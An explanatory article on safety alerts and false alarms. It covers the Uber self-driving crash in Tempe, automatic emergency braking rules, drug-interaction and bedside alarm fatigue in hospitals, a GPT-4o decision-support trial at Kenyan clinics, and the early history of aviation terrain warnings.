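The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly beforehand, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not programmed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

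### Holding back the brakes to limit false alarms

When the car detected the emergency, it took no evasive action for one second, as Uber had intended. Uber was concerned that the system would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist, so it added a delay, which it called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt increase in braking. During that second, the computer checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began.

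When the second ended, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If there was too little room left for that, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency, and less than 4 metres away when the one-second delay ended. Stopping from 43 mph at Uber's braking limit takes about 27 metres, so the collision was unavoidable within that limit. But police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit her if it had braked that hard immediately, but at perhaps 10 or 15 mph instead of 39.

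The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with a perfectly reliable alarm took 0.41 seconds just to respond to it, so no operator could have acted on the Tempe alert in time.

Uber had a reason to delay the brakes that did not apply to the alert. Needless hard braking can injure people in the car or cause a crash behind it, while a needless beep is mostly annoying. Operators might have learned to ignore frequent false beeps, but an operator already watching the road can check a beep at a glance. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably still have been too late to prevent the crash, though it might have led to some braking.

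The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, since its developers expect errors. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake to make an impact less severe, in a car with few other protections.

### The missing backups

Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's computer took control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

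In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigators, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which its pedestrian braking operated. But when Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

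Uber had also removed a second employee from the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road from the driver's seat while another, in the passenger seat, noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The NTSB pointed out that the remaining operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second employee could also have spotted hazards, and their presence would have reminded the driver to pay attention. The operator probably wouldn't have streamed a television show on her phone with a colleague beside her.

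Streaming records show that the operator was streaming video on her phone on the night of the crash. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

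Each car had a camera facing the operator, so managers could have discovered this kind of behaviour. Uber said that managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and recorded only the checks that found one. From April 2017 to February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The true number was probably higher, because there were so few checks. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

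### Who or what caused the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Two other factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated-vehicle testing.

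Automation complacency is a form of overreliance in which people fail to monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that fail less often. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so operators had seen many trips where nothing went wrong.

The operator bears clear responsibility. She deliberately used her phone against the rules, and Arizona prosecutors later charged her. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. A person could therefore have prevented it, but only by watching the road continuously and recognising the danger without the computer's help, because someone who waited for the computer's warning would have had only a fifth of a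 second to respond.

Uber had reduced false alarms by leaving more of the real emergencies to the operator. This would have been a reasonable trade if the operator had reliably caught them. Suppose the computer fails to deal with one hazard in 100, and an attentive operator misses one in 20 of those. Then one hazard in 2,000 gets past both. If the operator looks down a third of the time and misses everything then, about one in 300 gets past both. Improving the computer would leave the operator fewer hazards to catch, but it would also give the operator less reason to keep watching.

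Firing this operator before the crash would have removed one dangerous employee, but her replacement would have had the same job in the same car. The 18 phone violations suggest that the problem wasn't confined to one operator.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 with a second employee back in the car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Supervisors no longer had to wait for a colleague to report a problem.

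Volvo's warning and braking now stayed on while Uber's computer was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies had worked out which system should take priority when both tried to brake. The incompatibility was therefore real, but the companies fixed it within nine months.

Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

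Uber reported that removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms, but it had tested the change only at speeds up to 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car has to start braking farther from a possible hazard, when it is harder to tell whether the hazard is real.

### False braking in cars on sale

Ordinary drivers also encounter the false alarms that worried Uber. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints described braking at highway speeds while driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control were in use, so emergency braking may not have caused every incident. The same month, the agency began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. It had received 278 complaints that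 emergency braking had activated with nothing in the way, and six of these alleged a collision with minor injuries.

That is about one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. But complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily, since most drivers it happens to probably never write to the government.

The benefits are large by comparison. The United States has roughly two million police-reported rear-end crashes a year and somewhat under 300 million vehicles. At that rate, 1.7 million cars without emergency braking would run into the vehicle ahead about 12,000 times a year. A 43% reduction, the figure from the American study that MdynamiX describes, would prevent about 5,000 of those crashes. Even if false braking in the Hondas had caused a hundred times as many collisions as the complaints alleged, it would have caused about 600 over several years.

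This calculation is crude, but the gap is wide enough that a driver who switches off emergency braking because of a false activation is probably making a mistake. The mistake is understandable, because the driver notices every false activation but may believe after a correct one that they would have braked in time anyway.

Jessica Cicchino, who also worked on the 2023 dealership study, reported in 2022 that automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lights.

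### The American standard

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), a rule NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The system must operate at up to about 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In tests at any speed up to about 50 mph, the car must avoid touching a stationary vehicle with no help from the driver. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

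Carmakers may not give drivers a control that stops the system from meeting these requirements. This is stricter than the European default-on rule for lane-keeping and speed assistance, which allows an off switch. Police vehicles may have a secure off control. A carmaker may also let the system switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, which drivers use on rough ground, or when the driver selects a towing mode. The system must return to its compliant default each time the driver starts the car, unless the driver had left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

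Another exception lets the system switch off when the driver or the car activates a different system that would interfere with it. Volvo and Uber gave a similar reason for disabling emergency braking in the Tempe car. Read literally, the exception doesn't require the other system to provide equivalent protection, and the NTSB identified the lack of such protection as the weakness in Uber's design.

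The standard includes two tests for false activation, both at about 50 mph in daylight. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover trenches. In the second, it passes between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver, so milder braking would pass even if the driver noticed it.

These tests can rule out two known kinds of mistake, but they can't show how often a car will brake needlessly over thousands of miles of ordinary driving. The test conditions also exclude bridges and overhead signs. The limit covers only braking, so a car could sound a false warning at the steel plate and still pass. A long drive on public roads, like Euro NCAP's test of speed-limit displays, would give a better idea of what owners will face.

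The car must also monitor its emergency braking for faults and show the driver a warning light if it detects one, even if the only problem is dirt or another obstruction over a sensor. The light must also come on if the system adjusts itself and no longer meets the standard as a result. The driver therefore learns that the protection is reduced before needing it.

Carmakers have resisted parts of the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test, but denied the other changes petitioners requested (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), then challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reported that the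 case was on hold after the government announced in March 2026 that it was preparing changes to the rule.

Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment, although the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA said it proposed the delay because 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

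These two concerns are connected because a system must brake earlier at higher speeds. To stop short of a stationary car when braking at 0.9 g, it must start about 0.6 seconds before the expected collision at 25 mph and about 1.3 seconds before it at 50 mph. The earlier it has to brake, the more often the driver would have steered or braked in time without it. Requiring better performance from the same sensors could therefore cause more needless braking, and better sensors take time to develop.

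Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and that the original rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirms that the 20 manufacturers that promised to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles have done so. The delay would therefore mainly affect how well the systems work and how long carmakers may keep offering drivers an off switch. These figures don't show that carmakers could comply by 2029, because fitting a system is much easier than meeting the new standard.

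## Drug alerts and bedside alarms in hospitals

Emergency braking rarely interrupts a driver, but some doctors face safety alerts in almost every consultation. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, plus more than 4,000 reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

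Drug alerts come from the software doctors use to enter prescriptions. It checks each order against the patient's record and a database of rules, looking for a recorded allergy, a possible interaction with another drug, a duplicate prescription, an unusual dose, or a reason, such as age or poor kidney function, to choose something else. When it finds one of these, it usually opens a box that the doctor has to answer before continuing. If the alert is a soft stop, the doctor can dismiss the box, often by picking a reason from a list, and the order goes through. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor changes it or gets permission.

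Many of these alerts are correct but useless. Two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken both for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the effects with blood tests. The databases also list a very wide range of interactions. Brian Strom, who led a trial of hard stops, said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that very few of the millions of drug interactions have proven clinically important. Vendors have a legal reason to include doubtful interactions, since a missing warning could lead to a lawsuit.

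### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they should

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies from 55% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of many kinds of drug alert and finds a similar range of override rates, from 46% to 96%.

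As in air traffic control, ignoring an alert is not necessarily a mistake, so researchers have to check patients' charts to judge whether the clinician had a good reason. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of ignored alerts judged to have been ignored without good reason ranged from 3% to over 90%.

One large study of outpatients shows why the distinction matters. As HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about two million medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, and reviewers judged about half of these overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues give the results for each type of alert, including these six:

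| What the alert was about | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Interaction with another drug | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts. By a rough calculation from these rates, they wrongly overrode about 13,000 interaction alerts and about 1,600 allergy alerts. If a hospital worked first on the alerts its doctors overrode most, it would start with those for the preferred-drug list, which mostly concern cost. Allergy alerts seem to need better rules, but for interaction alerts the hospital would need to find out why doctors dismissed warnings that the reviewers thought they should have heeded.

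The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with Strom's view that very few interactions matter. The reviewers' standard probably explains part of the discrepancy. They compared each override with guidelines and the patient's chart, so they could judge an override inappropriate even if the patient was never in much danger. Standards also seem to vary between studies. Poly and colleagues list two intensive care studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which reviewers judged 0% and 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that only shows that they applied the same criteria consistently.

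There is less evidence on harm. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found only five studies that assessed clinical outcomes. So some overrides hurt patients, but nobody can calculate how many from the override rate.

### Is it fatigue?

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses as a person is exposed to more alerts, but they have rarely measured it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that stated how it measured alert fatigue, which was by the number of alerts. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate. In *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support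 System*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 106 randomised trials and found that only about 15% of those testing alerts measured fatigue. Only six of the 106 mentioned what other decision-support tools the site was already using.

Ray and colleagues point out that if clinicians were simply tired of alerts, they would override every type at a similar rate, but the rates in Nanji's study varied widely. Clinicians may instead have underestimated interaction alerts. If so, showing the severity of the interaction more clearly might help more than sending fewer alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes.

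Ancker and colleagues tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians have too many alerts, and too much else to think about, to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which an alert works when it is new but gradually loses its effect.

Their results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept each one. They also became 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The researchers also followed six new reminders over time, and only the one for flu vaccination in older patients had responses that peaked early and then fell. Many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in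 the season.

If the 30% drop is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who goes from three reminders per visit to four would accept about 7% fewer in total, because the lower acceptance rate outweighs the extra reminder. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit.

But the study compared different clinicians, so ignoring reminders could be part of the reason some clinicians received more of them. A reminder about an overdue test may keep coming back until somebody orders the test. Sicker patients also set off more alerts and leave clinicians less time to answer them.

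Doctors may still become desensitized to some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors could tire of these alerts more easily because recruiting for research may matter less to them than the patient's treatment.

Clinicians in the New York clinics accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the typical clinician accepted none. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept one (0.9% against 0.2%), which Ancker and colleagues suggest may be because they have less training in pharmacology. The absolute difference was tiny and nobody checked which group was right, so this is not good evidence that the doctors were overconfident.

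Doctors mostly complain that alerts are irrelevant or badly timed. The general practitioners in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies, valued alerts as a safety net but thought there were too many, doubted their accuracy and had too little time to deal with them in short consultations. A hospital clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and immediately getting an unrelated prompt to update the resuscitation plan. Another participant in that study reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

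### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and hard stops

Removing irrelevant alerts is the obvious remedy. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. The share could have fallen this much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. They would still benefit from having half as many interruptions. To show that they had also become more attentive, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the alerts it kept from before and after the change.

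Repeated alerts are a good place to start cutting. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in the New York study were repeats for the same patient within a year, and clinicians who had overridden an alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Suppressing repeats after an override would have removed many alerts, of which clinicians accepted only about one in a thousand. But a drug combination that was safe in March may not be safe in June if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated, so the software should show the alert again when a relevant test result or dose changes.

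Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same database of drug interactions, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other centre. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because the system did not let them override these, compared with 34% at the other centre. Moderately severe alerts give a better comparison because clinicians could override them at both centres. Clinicians accepted 29% of these at the centre with ranked alerts and 10% at the other, though other differences between the centres could explain some of that gap.

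There is less evidence for tailoring alerts to a clinician's role. The large gap between doctors and nurse practitioners suggests they need different alerts, and hospital staff complain about alerts that are somebody else's responsibility. Neither finding shows that tailoring improves prescribing.

Even without these refinements, alerts often have some effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Interaction alerts had one of the weakest records, with improvements in only 5 of 10 studies. An alert that doctors override 80% of the time can still be worthwhile if following it the other 20% of the time prevents serious harm, but few of the studies measured harm to patients.

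A hard stop makes an alert difficult to override. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, Strom and colleagues applied one to the interaction between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine quotes Strom as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

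*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the researchers in the trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber. The alert blocked the order and told the clinician to stop the other drug first or, if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get past the alert by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop".

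The alerts changed prescribing a great deal. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts that the software recorded but did not show in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but a difference remained at the end.

The hospitals' research ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays. The board had originally doubted that the trial was ethical because it was so sure the alert would work that it worried about withholding it from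 the control group.

Alerts involved only 52 patients in the hard-stop group, so about one in 13 of them had treatment delayed or omitted. The trial's main measure could not detect this problem because it counted a success whenever nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The researchers also did not determine how many bleeds the alert had prevented, so we don't know whether it did more good than harm.

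The trial shows that blocking an order lowers the risk of a harmful prescription but raises the risk that a patient goes without a needed drug. This is most acceptable when there is almost never a good reason to proceed with the order. Strom's example is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic did not meet that standard, since some patients need both. After the trial, the hospitals relied on phone calls from pharmacists, who can ask why the doctor wants the combination. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reasons.

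### Alarms at the bedside

A doctor has to answer a drug alert before finishing the prescription, but a nurse may hear a bedside alarm while caring for another patient. Intensive care monitors track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or the software detects an abnormal rhythm.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

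Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the heart tracings, other readings and the patients' records, and found that 88.8% were false. Even the true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an earlier study of a children's intensive-care unit, where staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

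In San Francisco, 11% of the rhythm alarms were true. People in the chemical-plant experiments mostly ignored similarly unreliable alarms once they had another task, and nurses nearly always have one.

Equipment already at the bedside could have prevented some of the false alarms. Each patient's electrodes provided seven views of the heart's electrical activity. When the signal was weak in some views, the monitor could miss heartbeats that were visible in others and sound a false alarm for a pause or a stopped heart. Using all seven views could reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

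The hospital's own settings added to the number of alarms. The manufacturer had set the monitor to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a silent message, but the hospital had changed this to a beep. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation could set off the beep repeatedly, even though staff already knew about the condition. Drew and colleagues recommend alarms only when the rhythm starts or stops. The hospital had also lowered the upper heart-rate limit from 150 to 130 beats per minute. Nurses have to work with all of these settings at once, though each might seem cautious to a committee considering it separately.

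Alarm overload has contributed to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who had a cardiac arrest at a prominent American hospital in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Staff did not respond to the alarms, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The Boston Globe identified the hospital as Massachusetts General and reported that a separate, more urgent crisis alarm could not sound because someone had left it switched off on the bedside monitor.

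A project at another Boston hospital suggests that removing alarms can be safe. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes the project, which took place on a general ward at Boston Medical Center. Most of the noise there came from heart-rate warnings that stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal, so staff could wait for them to end. The team set the limits at 45 and 130 beats per minute and turned the warnings into crisis alarms, which a nurse had to check and act on every time.

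Audible alarms fell by 89%. The team found no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half. Chance may explain part of that drop, because such emergencies are rare on a single ward and the project had no control group. But emergencies would probably not have fallen if the lost alarms had been important. The remaining alarms also became harder to ignore, and a nurse who has to respond every time has a good reason to adjust the limits for a patient whose normal heart rate is unusual.

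Some hospitals switch alarms off altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors, describes cases where alarms were off on purpose because nurses had been unable to cope with them before. The devices still record the patient's condition, but staff have to remember to check the readings.

### A language model that checks the clinician's work

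Rule-based software can match a drug to a list, but it cannot read a clinician's notes to find out why the patient needs the drug. A language model can, so it could in principle give fewer irrelevant alerts. The largest tests so far come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. They treat conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure.

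Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a tool called AI Consult. In its first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice from a language model. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. Penda therefore made the second version automatic. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

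- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern. The clinician has to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but may then leave the decision unchanged.

Penda spent a lot of time on details that might have led clinicians to ignore the tool. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were normal in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of the unfinished notes, and so another red alert. Penda fixed this. It also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming, and chose a fast model over slower ones that reasoned better because advice is of little use once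 the patient has left for the pharmacy.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits. For the other half, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. They measured how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate.

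In the first month, that rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so low precision doesn't seem to explain the small difference. Part of the problem was that the software was often slow and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had moved on. Changing a prescription then meant finding the patient and explaining the mistake.

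Penda responded by speeding up the tool and coaching clinicians to write notes during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers shared cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate then fell substantially. Since Penda made these changes at about the same time, the study cannot show which of them worked.

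The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had improved their practice, but clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert. Both explanations are plausible, and a score based on the model's own judgement doesn't show which is right. A better record of vital signs is useful in either case.

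An independent check was therefore important. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These gains are useful, but the figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, and the tool left most of these errors in place. The raters saw only the written record, so better notes could have made some of the care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

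*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed almost immediately with a randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients' health. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients recover, although a modest benefit remains possible.

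The trial also provides the best evidence on how clinicians handled the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

Clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts, a strong response compared with drug interaction alerts, about 80% of which they override. The comparison is loose, because following part of a long recommendation is easier than cancelling a prescription, but it fits the idea that people respond more to alerts that are usually right. Accuracy was still not enough to make clinicians follow the advice fully.

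The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use, unlike the second phase of the earlier study. More coaching might have produced a larger effect. The control group may also have already benefited, since the trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, and colleagues could share what they had learned. These possibilities don't make the result a success, but they are reasons not to treat it as the most such a tool could achieve.

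The outcome was also difficult to improve because about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. The two-week follow-up was also short. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A child with such a defect could go home undiagnosed and still seem well after two weeks, so the trial would not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

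## Terrain warnings in aviation

A pilot who hears a terrain warning may have less than half a minute to act, often at night or in cloud, whereas a clinician who gets a red alert can usually take a minute to reread the notes. Airlines use terrain warnings to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), such crashes had killed more people than any other type of airline accident.

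### From radio altimeter to terrain map

In 1971, after an airliner struck a power-line cable on approach, the NTSB asked for a device that would warn crews when they were too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, replied that existing instruments and procedures were safe if crews stayed disciplined. Three years later, it required large airlines to have ground-proximity warnings.

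The early system used a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground below to measure the aircraft's height. A computer combined this height with the descent rate, airspeed and position of the wheels and flaps, and gave a warning if the ground was getting closer too quickly. The system could not detect terrain ahead, so an aircraft heading for a cliff would get no warning until it was too late. It might also give a needless warning when an aircraft crossed a ridge at a safe height, because the ground rose quickly beneath the aircraft.

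Landings were a particular problem because they bring the aircraft close to the ground on purpose. Designers therefore made the system less sensitive when the wheels and flaps were down. In that configuration, the Korean Air Boeing 747 that crashed on Guam in 1997 had to be closing on the ground at more than 2,500 feet per minute to set off the "terrain" or "pull up" warning. The lower sensitivity reduced needless warnings, but about 70% of crashes into terrain happened during approach and landing.

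The FAA certified an improved system in 1997. It compares the aircraft's position, from satellites or other navigation equipment, with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. It also checks that the aircraft is above a minimum safe height around each airport, whatever the position of the landing gear and flaps.

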